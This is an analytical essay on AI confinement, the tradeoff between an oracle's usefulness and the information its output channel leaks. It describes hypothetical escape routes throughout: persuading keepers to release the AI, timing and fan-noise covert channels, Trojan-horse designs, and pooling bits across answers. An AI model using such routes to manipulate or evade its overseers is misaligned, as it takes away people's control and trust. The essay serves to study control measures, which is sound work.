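# The tradeoff between the usefulness of a confined AI and the leakiness of its output channel

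## What a confined AI is and what passes through its output channel

A confined AI runs on isolated hardware and can affect the rest of the world only through a channel its keepers have allowed. The keepers are the people who run the system, read its answers and could release it. Between about 2000 and 2014, several writers on the risks of advanced AI considered confinement, or "boxing", as a way to get some use out of a machine whose goals nobody could vouch for. They repeatedly found that such a machine is useful only if it gives its keepers information, and that any information it gives them can affect what they do next.

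In the simplest version, the AI runs on a computer in a locked room with no network connection and can act only through a text terminal. A keeper types a question asking which of eight compounds is most likely to slow the growth of a tumour, then uses the AI's written answer to tell a laboratory what to test first. The terminal's text output is the output channel, and the AI can be useful only through it. The keeper also notices how long the AI took to answer, and perhaps how loud the computer's fan became. These are covert channels, which are routes that the designers never intended to carry information. A leak is any effect outside the confinement that the keepers did not authorise, including unwanted influence through an answer that they did authorise.

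An AI that acts only by answering questions is called an oracle, a name that an entry on the forum LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling such a system. Confinement is a separate property, since keepers can confine any sort of AI and could in principle leave an oracle unconfined. Most writers had a confined oracle in mind, usually a superintelligent one, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion.

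Some doubted that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could exist. LessWrong summarises an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that any such system would have goals of its own. Very few of the possible beliefs about a question are correct, so a system that reliably reaches correct ones must be selecting them, which makes it an optimiser for correct belief. It might then work out that it could answer better by converting the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. The last step looks weakest. A chess program searches among moves, not among ways to get a bigger computer, and an oracle might likewise search only among answers. The argument doesn't settle whether that separation would survive in a system clever enough to be worth confining, but it does give a reason to confine an oracle rather than rely on it only answering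 questions.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The vocabulary of confinement comes from computer security and originally had nothing to do with AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. For example, a company might run a borrowed tax program on its accounts. The company needs the results but does not want the accounts to reach the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that if the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results to claim compensation, but a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign that it has done so.

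He sorted the routes by which data might escape into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A storage channel is anything that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file. Some of these are hard to recognise as storage. Suppose the operating system prevents two programs from having the same file open at once. The service can hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the owner's program can read each bit by trying to open the file. With two more files to keep the programs in step, the service can send a stream of bits this way.

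Lampson defines covert channels as those not meant to carry information at all. For example, a service can vary how heavily it computes while another program on the same machine watches the system slow down and speed up. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, use the name "timing channel" when the information is in when something happens rather than what happens. These signals are noisy and can be very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will get a message through if the service has any effect on the system, however small.

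Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill, which the service's owner must receive and the customer knows about and approves. Yet the service could choose the total so that its digits encode information about the accounts. For example, it might charge $41.07 instead of $41.08 to signal to the owner that the company is losing money. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures.

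Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. He thought this sufficient but "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A second remedy, masking, lets the customer decide everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This works rather well for the bill. The owner publishes a price list, the customer calculates the total from it, and the service can accept that total or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down. That can be inefficient, so Lampson offered a less demanding option to customers who would tolerate some leakage, which was to limit how much information the channels can carry. He also conceded that nobody was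 likely to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### When the confined program is an AI

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI in response to Chalmers (2010), who had discussed the ideal of a "leakproof" virtual world for testing intelligent machines in *The Singularity*. Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an artificially intelligent entity in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, over legitimate or covert channels, without permission from the authority in charge of the confinement. This definition covers information that enters the box as well as information that leaves it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that presents Lampson's rules as minimum requirements for confining advanced AI, also lists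 inward leakage as a hazard, because an AI that learns about the outside world may find weaknesses in it to exploit.

Covert channels work in much the same way for a confined AI as for tax software. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. The authorised channel changes much more. Lampson's bill does harm only if the program's owner receives it and decodes it. A confined AI needs no accomplice, because it may be trying to affect the person who reads its answer. It doesn't need to know any secrets either. The 2024 survey describes a hypothetical AI that offers a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in exchange for its freedom. The offer passes through the approved channel in plain words, with no hidden message, and works only if it persuades the guard. This is known in security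 as social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by manipulating the people who operate it.

Definitions modelled on secrecy have trouble with an AI that manipulates its keepers. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) calls a machine "contained" if neither its way of computing nor any of its outputs encodes or entails a leak of classified information. A message that frightens a keeper into plugging in a network cable might satisfy that definition, unless one reads "entails" very broadly. Yampolskiy's wording is broader but, read literally, has a similar gap, because the keepers authorised the conversation in which the AI persuaded them. These gaps are the reason to count unwanted influence as a leak even when it arrives in a permitted answer.

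Lampson's masking remedy also fails here. It works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount and set it in advance. Keepers who ask which of eight compounds will slow a tumour can't work out the answer themselves, and if they dictated it they would have no use for the machine. They can still limit how much the channel carries, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding option. Discussing such a limit requires a unit for measuring what passes through the channel.

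### Bits and bandwidth

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely answers. A yes or no carries one bit if the keeper has no idea which to expect. A choice among eight compounds carries three bits, because three halvings (eight to four, four to two, two to one) single out one compound. In general, *b* bits can pick out one of 2^*b* possibilities, and a choice among *N* equally likely answers carries log₂ *N* bits. The total on Lampson's bill, if it is below $10,000 and stated to the cent, can take a million values, so it can carry about 20 bits, which is within his "tens of bits".

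When answers are not equally likely, they carry less information on average. If a keeper is 99 per cent sure that the answer will be no, and is right to be, a yes-or-no reply carries only about 0.08 of a bit on average. The number of permitted answers is still a safer guide to risk, because an AI trying to send a signal will choose whichever answer serves that purpose, regardless of what the keepers expect.

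Ordinary text carries far more information than a multiple-choice answer, but less than its number of letters suggests, because much of it is predictable. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. Shannon had a person guess a passage one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one test, the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters and got the next one right on the first try 80 times out of 100. From the full pattern of guesses, Shannon calculated that the true figure lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting the space as a character, and he warned of considerable sampling error.

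A page of 500 words, at Shannon's average of 4.5 letters a word plus a space, has about 2,750 characters. At one bit per character, it carries about 2,750 bits, or between 1,650 and 3,575 by Shannon's bounds. So there are about 2^2,750 different pages of plausible English prose, a number with more than 800 digits, and an AI that may write a page can choose any of them. If the keepers also accept gibberish, the AI can use the 26 letters and the space in any order, which carries up to 4.76 bits per character, or about 13,000 bits for the page.

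Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per answer or per unit of time. The distinction matters because short answers add up. An AI that picks one compound out of eight every day sends three bits a day, or 1,095 bits a year, which is still less than half a page of prose. Covert channels add to the total, sometimes by more than the official answer does. Suppose the keepers allow only a yes or a no, but the AI can reply at any time within a minute, and the keeper at the terminal notices the delay to the nearest second. The delay can take 60 values and so carries up to 5.9 bits, nearly six times as much as the reply. Keepers who want a one-bit channel therefore have to control when each answer appears as well as its wording, for example by showing every answer exactly one minute after the question.

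### Why a box looked attractive

For most of this period, the subject was discussed mainly by enthusiasts. The statistician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but according to Chalmers, academics largely ignored the idea, with a few exceptions such as Bostrom and Robin Hanson, and discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, came from the same circles. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wrote about the question in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied there in 2012. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also published their paper on oracles in 2012, and Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2014 book.

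Confinement was appealing because the alternative, giving the AI goals that people could trust, seemed hard. Chalmers explained why. Programmers might write a goal directly into some systems, but they can only indirectly influence the values of a system produced by learning or evolution. Even good values may not survive when the system designs its successors. Slightly wrong values could be as bad as malice. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, Chalmers did not expect humans to last. Some researchers hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay benign, but he thought it optimistic to expect the first such machines to be developed that way. *Thinking inside the box* likewise describes the general problem as "considerably harder than expected".

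Compared with all that, a locked room and a terminal looked easy. Keepers could apparently use the machine, or at least study it, before anyone had settled what its goals were. Even proponents did not expect confinement to last for ever. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm while people drew some benefit from the machine. Chalmers still favoured virtual worlds for the early stages, but had already judged a truly leakproof one "impossible, or at least pointless".

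## The argument that a useful channel gives influence over the keepers

When Chalmers called a truly leakproof virtual world "impossible, or at least pointless", he was compressing an argument that others had already made in pieces. None of them numbered the steps, but four premises cover what they wrote:

1. A confined AI is useful only if its output changes what its keepers believe or do.
2. Whoever chooses the output has some influence over what that change is.
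3. An AI smarter than its keepers can predict their reactions to a message better than they can.
4. The keepers can release the AI, or can do things for it in the outside world.

If all four premises hold, a useful output channel gives the AI a way to pursue ends that its keepers would reject. Stronger barriers around the AI don't prevent this, because it acts through the answers its keepers asked for. How much influence the AI would gain this way remains an open question.

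### Earlier versions

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because a mind much faster than its masters could come up with "helpful advice" that would set it free. Yudkowsky's 2002 web page on the same worry opens with an imaginary conversation. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers, who would keep the AI inside until they believed it was safe. The other answers that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human intelligence, would talk them into letting it out, however secure the box, because "Humans are not secure." When the first speaker objects that he could always say no, the second replies that the AI would make him want to say yes.

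Both speakers assume that the programmers will talk to the AI and can open the box. They disagree only about how well a clever enough machine could predict and influence a person who has made up his mind. On that point, Yudkowsky offered role-played tests, which he called "strictly anecdotal evidence".

His essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) considers an imagined proposal to give an oracle AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world other than through its conversation with the programmers. He replied that no machine could comply, because a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and chaotic processes such as the weather can magnify tiny disturbances. Since every possible action would incur the same infinite penalty, the rule would give the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. He admitted that this defeats only a crude version of the proposal, and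 he did not claim that nobody could build an oracle. The more important problem here is that the rule exempts whatever the AI brings about by talking, so it would permit manipulation even if someone solved the problem of stray physical effects.

A reader commenting on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that an oracle acts on the world through its advice, and that an AI with weaker means of acting is also less useful to its owners.

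### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers first presented his version in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Wood (2009) reported the talk's four recommendations, which were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (in the film *The Matrix*, the pill that lets someone out of the simulation), give the simulation no external input, and go slowly. Wood described this chiefly as a hopeful proposal for controlling an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. But a commenter on the report recalled Chalmers saying that a simulation would be pointless if no information ever came out of it.

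The 2010 paper discussed that objection at much greater length. Chalmers began with the case for a virtual world. Robots that share our physical environment might compete with us for space and energy and could injure us directly, while an AI in a simulation can do neither. If the designers choose the simulation's laws so that nothing done inside it can create a way out, they can watch the AI in many environments and decide whether it is benign before giving it any access to the real world.

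Chalmers wrote that an AI must have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting, and that at a minimum we must be able to observe it. Observation carries information out of the simulation, and that information affects the people who receive it, so nobody can observe a simulation that is leakproof in the strict sense.

"Pointless" here has to mean pointless for the keepers, who can't use a sealed world. Chalmers thought the AIs in such a world might be conscious, in which case switching it off would be "a form of genocide", so the world might still matter a great deal to its inhabitants.

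Observing a confined AI is riskier when the observers can act on what they see. Chalmers expected the creators to keep some means of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body, and he noted that many of the benefits may depend on that access. An AI that knew about us and could talk to us could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming months if it were released. It might not need to lie. If it really could cure a disease, saying so would be among its strongest arguments for release, and keepers who refused would have to accept deaths it could have prevented.

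Chalmers distinguished systems somewhat above human intelligence, which he called AI+, from systems as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice, which he called AI++. He thought an AI++ could easily work out how human psychology functions and then determine which communications would get it access. He concluded that, when such a system is confined to a virtual world, "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

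Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages. He thought keepers who avoided red pills and communication could reasonably hope for at least an initial period of observing AI and AI+ without handing over control, and that this was almost certainly safer than starting with robots. But the AI could run only as fast as the computer simulating its world, and fully simulating something like real physics would take enormous computing power. A design needing less computing power would give the world simple physics and run the minds as separate programs. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their heads, and would have trouble studying or improving their own thinking. Chalmers thought slower progress might not be bad, since the keepers could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. They could then open communication in stages if they liked what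 they found, or leave the systems in isolation and slow the simulation down if they didn't.

### Information that leaks in

In the 2009 talk, Chalmers emphasized the information that enters the box more than the information that leaves it. Wood quotes him as saying, "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". The simulated minds must not be able to see how their observers react, since they could learn from those reactions how to manipulate the observers.

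The paper explains why refusing to talk to the AI is not enough. An AI++ that had read human texts could model much of our psychology without talking to us. If it suspected that someone was watching, it could behave in whatever way would lead the watchers to let it out. The keepers would therefore have to withhold human texts as well as conversation, and remove as many signs as possible that anyone had designed its world. Chalmers doubted that this would be enough for an AI++, which might find hints the designers had missed or plan for the mere possibility that they existed.

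Commenting on Wood's report, gwern argued that "no external input" would be a hard condition to meet, because a virtual world capable of growing an AI would need constant data and maintenance from outside. Gwern added that ordinary programs have often detected that they are running on a simulated machine.

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a story told from inside the box to explore how much a confined mind could learn from a little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, people see the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and realise that the flickers form a binary pattern. After about a month and a half they have received a picture of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. More pictures follow every ten years, and scientists gradually infer the physics of the senders' universe. Much later the senders try, clumsily, to teach them the word "rock". The humans conclude that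 the senders are not very bright, model their psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and take over.

The story makes it plausible that an AI could extract more from an input than its keepers realised was there. It is less persuasive as evidence about a nearly sealed box. Its humans have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the senders, so they think about 60 billion times faster. Their input is also large. If the pictures kept arriving every ten years, two thousand years of them would amount to about 840 million bits, although many of those bits repeat. The humans also receive language lessons before they attempt any persuasion. *That Alien Message* acknowledges a limit on inference. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity gives no information about it. An AI whose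 data had no correlation with human psychology would learn nothing about its keepers from that data, however intelligent it was. Such data would be hard to find because people have to build the box and choose what goes into it.

Restricting input also makes the AI less useful. Keepers who want to know which of eight compounds will slow a tumour have to give the AI information about tumours and compounds, and probably about human biology and the research literature. An AI with no information about human beings can't help them. Chalmers's strict version is therefore suitable while the keepers want to study the AI itself, but poorly suited to getting answers about their own world.

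Chalmers qualified the point about observation in 2012, when he replied to commentators on his paper. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that we probably live in a simulation, and that its creators would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unobserved, and collect statistics at the end. Such simulations might pose little danger, he wrote, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed ones. The simulators would still learn something from the statistics, so some information would get out. But when the results are averaged over a million simulations, the inhabitants of any one have almost no influence over what the simulators read, unless the inhabitants of many simulations reason alike and make the same choices.

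### Three things called a leak

Chalmers wrote of both information and systems leaking out of a virtual world, and the two are easy to confuse. People use "leaking" for three different events.

Sometimes information leaves by a route that the keepers did not allow. Yudkowsky's page gives the example of an "input-only" internet connection that lets an AI request any web page. Each request goes to the outside world, and the AI can write a message into the address it requests. This is Lampson's old problem of covert channels, and the AI can use them without persuading anyone.

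The AI may instead use a permitted answer to get its keepers to do something they would reject if they understood it. The same page gives the example of a keeper who asks for a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that builds things at molecular scale, and accepts the complex design that the AI sends through the authorised channel. The finished device might do whatever the AI intended. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his test in which such a "Trojan Horse" gift would count as a win for the AI.

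In the remaining case, the keepers open the box. Under the main rules of the test, the AI side won only if the keeper voluntarily did this, so a keeper who accepted the blueprint but kept the box shut had not lost.

Chalmers's remark that observation leaks information does not fit neatly into any of these, because the keepers authorise the observation themselves. The remark establishes that observers are open to influence. To conclude that the AI could be released, he also needed the point that humans control access.

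Release is not always a leak. Responding to Yampolskiy's attempt to formalise leakproofing, Chalmers doubted Yampolskiy's view that keepers should never release the AI, even with reason to believe it benign. He argued that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ eventually, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. On that view, keepers who have checked the system properly may have good reason to release it. The release is a leak if the AI steered them into the decision, but they may be unable to tell the difference, since in both cases they believe that release is right. Counting escapes would therefore miss part of the problem, because influence over the keepers' judgement can do harm while the AI is still confined, and can turn an apparently authorised release into a leak.

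### A thermometer, a forecaster and an adviser

The four premises can be tested on more ordinary cases than a superintelligence. In the first, a gardener opens the greenhouse vents whenever a thermometer passes 30 degrees. In the second, a ferry company cancels sailings when a forecaster warns of a storm. In the third, a client moves her savings on the recommendation of an adviser who secretly earns a commission from one of the funds.

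| Premise | Thermometer | Weather forecaster | Adviser with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only by changing beliefs or actions | Yes: the gardener opens the vents | Yes: the company cancels a sailing | Yes: the client moves her savings |
| The sender chooses the message | No: the temperature fixes the reading | Partly: the forecaster chooses the wording and when to warn | Yes: the adviser chooses which funds to praise |
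| The sender predicts the reader better than she can | No | Perhaps, after years of watching how the company responds | Perhaps, after many similar clients |
| The reader can serve the sender's ends | The thermometer has none | Yes, but the forecaster mostly wants to be right | Yes: she can sign the transfer |

A useful output channel doesn't by itself give a confined AI influence over its keepers. The argument also requires that the output depend on a choice, and that the choice depend on what the keepers will do in response. A thermometer changes what a gardener does every hot day, but it has no influence over her in this sense because nothing selects its readings for their effect on her. Someone who held a match under the bulb to change what she does would have that influence.

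A forecaster who fears being blamed for a wreck more than for a needless cancellation might choose to announce a 50 per cent chance of a storm while believing the chance is 30. The company would then be a little more cautious than it wants to be. But the forecaster and the company mostly want the same things, and the weather arrives the next day, so anyone can compare a year of warnings with a year of storms. The adviser's client, by contrast, may wait decades to discover how her money would have done elsewhere, and may never find out about the commission.

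The example of the adviser also shows that the premise about prediction is stronger than the argument needs. A client who has decided to buy whatever he recommends can predict her own reaction, but he can still steer her because he knows something about the funds that she doesn't. Keepers who ask about the eight compounds are in the same position. They know they will test whichever one the AI names, so an AI that wanted to waste their year would need to know which compound was useless, but nothing about psychology. A model of the keepers becomes important when the AI wants them to do something they had not already planned, such as connecting a network cable.

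### The weak conclusion and the strong one

Let *M* be the set of messages that the channel permits, and let *r*(*m*) be the keepers' response to message *m*, including any change in what they believe. The channel gives them useful information only if *r*(*m*) differs for at least two messages in *M*, since otherwise they would respond the same way whatever they read. But if *r*(*m*) differs between messages, then whoever picks the message picks among the keepers' responses.

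The weak conclusion is that a useful channel gives its sender some influence. This follows almost from the meaning of "useful", doesn't depend on superintelligence, and holds for the forecaster as well as the adviser. But it leaves open whether the keepers would regret any of the available actions.

The strong conclusion is that the AI will have enough influence to get out. This requires a permitted message that would lead the keepers to release the AI, or to do something with the same result. The AI must also understand its readers well enough to identify that message, and must prefer the result to what it would get by answering honestly. Greater intelligence helps the AI choose among the messages in *M*, but doesn't add any. For example, if the keepers accept only the name of one of eight compounds, and respond only by testing it, the AI can't get them to plug in a network cable, whichever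 name it chooses.

That example holds only if the keepers' responses stay fixed and there is no covert channel, and neither is guaranteed. After a year of correct answers, the keepers may respond to the same compound name by trusting the AI with a larger question. If they can see how long each answer took, the AI can vary its timing to send more distinct messages than they intended to allow.

Chalmers's strong claims are conditional on the AI's goals. He wrote that an AI++ would escape *if it wants to*, having adopted the working assumption, which might be too anthropomorphic, that AI systems have goals and preferences. He had also set aside systems that answer questions without having goals of their own. He thought these might pose fewer risks, but he doubted that they would be feasible and expected people to build autonomous systems eventually anyway. His argument about escape therefore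 doesn't apply to a system without such goals. However, an AI with no interest in escaping could still have unwanted influence. If it always chose the answer its keepers would like best, it could mislead them badly.

The claim about modelling the keepers is the hardest to assess. Chalmers's comparison with mice supports it less well than it first appears to, because people's enormous power over mice depends on physical access, for example to set traps, and not on persuasion. A superintelligence with only a text channel can use only what its readers respond to. Human readers respond to far more than mice do, including promises, threats, evidence and moral arguments, so the comparison may understate how easily words could move them. Chalmers gave no measurement to support "almost certainly". He cited Yudkowsky's role-played tests in a footnote, and otherwise relied on the reader's sense of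 what a vastly superior mind could do.

Keepers can also make the strong conclusion less likely, while giving up little, by resolving never to open the box, whatever the AI tells them. If they keep that resolution, no message leads directly to release, and the channel remains useful because they can still test the compounds the AI names. The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue takes this position, and the other speaker only predicts that he will break his resolution. The resolution doesn't protect against the blueprint, though, because building a device isn't opening the box. To block that route as well, the keepers would have to refuse any answer they couldn't fully understand, or make the channel too narrow to carry a blueprint. Naming one of eight compounds takes three bits, far fewer than a blueprint for a complex machine.

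## How much good or harm a given number of bits can do

To decide how narrow to make the channel, keepers need a general rule for how much good or harm an AI could do with a given number of bits. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, called for research on this question. They wanted communication protocols that would stop an AI from sending messages complex enough for social engineering, and said researchers would need to find out how much information can pass under maximum security.

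Elementary probability gives part of the answer. The bound below was derived for this report, not quoted from Babcock and colleagues or other writers on confinement.

### A bound from random answers

Suppose someone secretly replaces the AI with a device that tosses coins to pick each reply from the permitted answers. The keepers ask their questions as usual. The answers total *b* bits over the whole exchange. Let *p* be the probability that some particular outcome follows, such as the keepers opening the box.

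Now consider what a real AI would have replied. Whatever its answers, the coins match all of them with probability 2^−*b*, because *b* fair coins each have to land the right way. When they do match, the keepers read the same words and do the same things. So if the AI would have brought about the outcome with probability *q*, random answers bring it about with probability at least 2^−*b* × *q*. Rearranging gives:

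*q* ≤ 2^*b* × *p*

A *b*-bit answer can make an outcome at most 2^*b* times as likely as a random answer would. An AI can sometimes reach this limit. For example, if one of the eight compounds would start a fire in the laboratory, a random answer leads to a fire one time in eight. An AI that knows which compound it is can start the fire every time, which is 2^3 times as often.

The bound holds however intelligent the answerer is. Chalmers's AI++ would be far better than a person at finding the worst permitted answer, but the bound already allows for that answer being chosen. The bound also holds if the AI knows facts its keepers don't, because the coins land independently of those facts. The same factor limits average losses, so if random answers would cost the keepers $1 on average, ten bits of malicious answers can't cost them more than $1,024 on average.

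### Compounds found and disasters risked

If random answers would cause a disaster with probability 10^−12, an AI that outputs 20 bits could cause it with probability at most about 10^−6, since 20 bits can multiply the probability by at most about a million. With 30 bits, the limit rises to about one in a thousand. At 40 bits or more, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out.

Disaster can be unlikely even without a guarantee. If an earthquake would open the box with probability 10^−12 whatever the AI answered, then no number of bits would help the AI. The AI can approach the bound only when a few answers account for most of the risk and it can identify them.

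As an example of the benefit, suppose the keepers have 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which works, and can test only one at a time. Without help they need 512.5 trials on average. Each correct bit halves the list, so after *b* bits they need (1,024/2^*b* + 1)/2 trials on average. With ten correct bits they need one trial.

| Bits received | Average trials to find the compound | Limit on the chance of a disaster with *p* = 10^−12 |
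|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512.5 | 10^−12 |
| 1 | 256.5 | 2 × 10^−12 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 3.2 × 10^−11 |
| 10 | 1 | about 10^−9 |
| 20 | 1 | about 10^−6 |
| 30 | 1 | about 10^−3 |
| 40 or more | 1 | no guarantee |

The first bit saves 256 trials and the tenth saves half a trial, while every bit doubles the upper limit on harm. The keepers have no reason to accept an eleventh bit for this question. Ten bits seem well worth the risk if the figure of 10^−12 is right. Some valuable questions need even fewer bits, such as Yampolskiy's example of which of two possible cures to pursue.

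The bound applies equally to good and bad outcomes. Ten bits that can pick out the one compound that works can also pick out the most dangerous compound on the list. If a random choice would poison a technician one time in 1,024, the upper bound on the probability of deliberate poisoning is 1. So the 10^−12 in the table can't apply to every harm the AI might do. It could apply to an unlikely one, such as the keepers opening the box after reading the name of a compound.

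The table also assumes that the AI is honest. If the AI names a useless compound, the keepers discover this with one test and go on to the other 1,023. They need 513 trials on average, only half a trial more than if they had never asked. A false one-bit answer does much more harm, because one test can't expose it. Keepers who believe it test all 512 compounds in the wrong half of the list before they turn to the rest, and need 768.5 trials on average.

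### What the keepers have to count

The bound holds only if *b* covers everything the AI can vary and the keepers can notice. A refusal is also an answer, so an AI that may reply "yes", "no" or "I can't answer that" can send log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Timing can add more. With 1,024 names, the option to refuse and 60 distinguishable delays, the AI has 61,500 possible signals, or about 15.9 bits. It can then make a bad outcome about 60 times as likely as the keepers would calculate from the ten-bit answer alone.

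The bits in separate answers also add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered keepers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the keepers can't check the first half before they receive the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Five bits multiply *p* by at most 32, but the two answers together multiply it by up to 1,024. For the same reason, an AI that names one of eight compounds each day passes 40 bits on the fourteenth day, and the guarantee in the table no longer holds.

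The keepers also have to treat the coin-tossing device's answers as they would treat the AI's. If they knew the answers were random, they would ignore them, and the resulting tiny *p* would not measure how they respond to a machine they believe. Trust built up over a year of correct answers complicates this. The keepers can count every bit since the first day, which makes *b* large, or only today's answer. If they count only today's, *p* has to reflect the trust they have now, so they can't reuse an estimate made when they were still suspicious.

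The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. Keepers could try to measure it by running drills with random answers. If 1,000 drills passed without a disaster, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* was below about 0.003. That would limit the risk of disaster from a three-bit answer to 2.4 per cent, but it would give no guarantee for a ten-bit answer. Supporting the 10^−12 in the table would take about three trillion uneventful drills, so in practice any such figure comes from judgement about how people would behave.

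### A yes that opens the box

Some questions make *p* large however narrow the channel is. If the keepers ask "Should we release you?" and will do as the answer says, a random yes or no releases the AI half the time. One bit chosen by the AI can double that probability to 1. The AI doesn't need to understand human psychology or make an argument, because the keepers have decided in advance to release it if it says yes.

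A limit based only on how complex a message is can't rule out serious harm. Babcock and colleagues hoped to block messages complex enough for social engineering, but a plain "yes" would still get through, and it can do a great deal of harm if the question has given it a harmful meaning.

If random answers would produce an outcome with probability *p* = 2^−*k*, an AI with *b* bits can produce it with probability at most 2^(*b*−*k*). This bound reaches 1 when *b* equals *k*, so from there on it guarantees nothing. The value of *k* is about 40 for the one-in-a-trillion disaster and 1 for the release question.

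For a harm that requires one exact text, *k* grows with the length of the text. A random typist using 26 letters and a space would produce a particular 100-character appeal with probability 27^−100, so *k* is about 475. But many other appeals might work equally well, and each would lower *k*. Nobody has a list of them, so it is hard for keepers to follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion to estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and keep the output shorter than that.

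The risk depends on both *b* and *k*. The channel determines *b*, the number of bits, which an engineer can measure at least roughly. *k* depends on what the keepers ask and what they are prepared to do with the answer. Narrowing the channel from 20 bits to 10 makes the bound about a thousand times tighter, but a keeper who starts to treat the answers as instructions could quickly undo that improvement.

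### Thresholds in bits per second

Computer security has a longer history of deciding how much leakage to tolerate. The US Department of Defense first published its criteria for judging the security of computer systems, usually called the Orange Book, on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives numbers for the leakage routes that Lampson had described ten years earlier.

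The chapter classes a covert channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system was to let administrators audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

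These thresholds were compromises. Designers knew how to slow many covert channels further, but the same techniques often slowed the system for its legitimate users, and some channels were built deep into the design. The chapter allowed low-rate channels because removing them could be very expensive, and it did not claim that a slow leak was harmless.

The thresholds look high for a confined AI. A channel of 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 31 pages of English at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. In 40 seconds it carries 40 bits, enough to use up the guarantee against the one-in-a-trillion disaster. At 1 bit every 10 seconds, the rate at which auditing was supposed to begin, 40 bits still take less than seven minutes.

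### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explained why a rate alone can mislead. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and their target was the habit of judging a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably over the long run. (They also objected to calling this "bandwidth", which engineers use for a range of signal frequencies, though the looser sense survives in the phrase "low-bandwidth oracle".)

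They described a channel that slows down each time someone uses it. The first bit takes 1 clock tick, the second takes 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate, *n*/(2^*n* − 1), falls towards zero as the message grows. The channel's capacity is zero by the standard definition, yet the sender can deliver four bits without error in 15 ticks.

If a tick is one second, this channel takes about 17 minutes to send the ten bits that identify one of the 1,024 compounds, 12 days to send 20 bits, and nearly 35,000 years to send 40. It therefore gives good protection against a harm that takes 40 bits and almost none against a harm that takes ten, although its capacity is zero. Moskowitz and Kang gave a more extreme example of a zero-capacity channel, one that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward.

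Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers supplement channel capacity with a "small message criterion", which would specify how many bits a system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. Someone protecting a ten-bit secret, for instance, would have to decide whether it matters if the leak takes a second or a week, and how garbled the secret must be for the leak to pose no threat. They set no numbers, since these depend on the secret, but suggested tightening the criterion as messages become more sensitive.

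For a confined AI, this favours limiting total bits over limiting speed. A channel that carries one yes or no a month is very slow, but it can still carry the AI's answer to "Should we release you?" Delay helps if the keepers use the time to check earlier answers or reconsider. If they simply wait, the AI has the same choice of answers as before.

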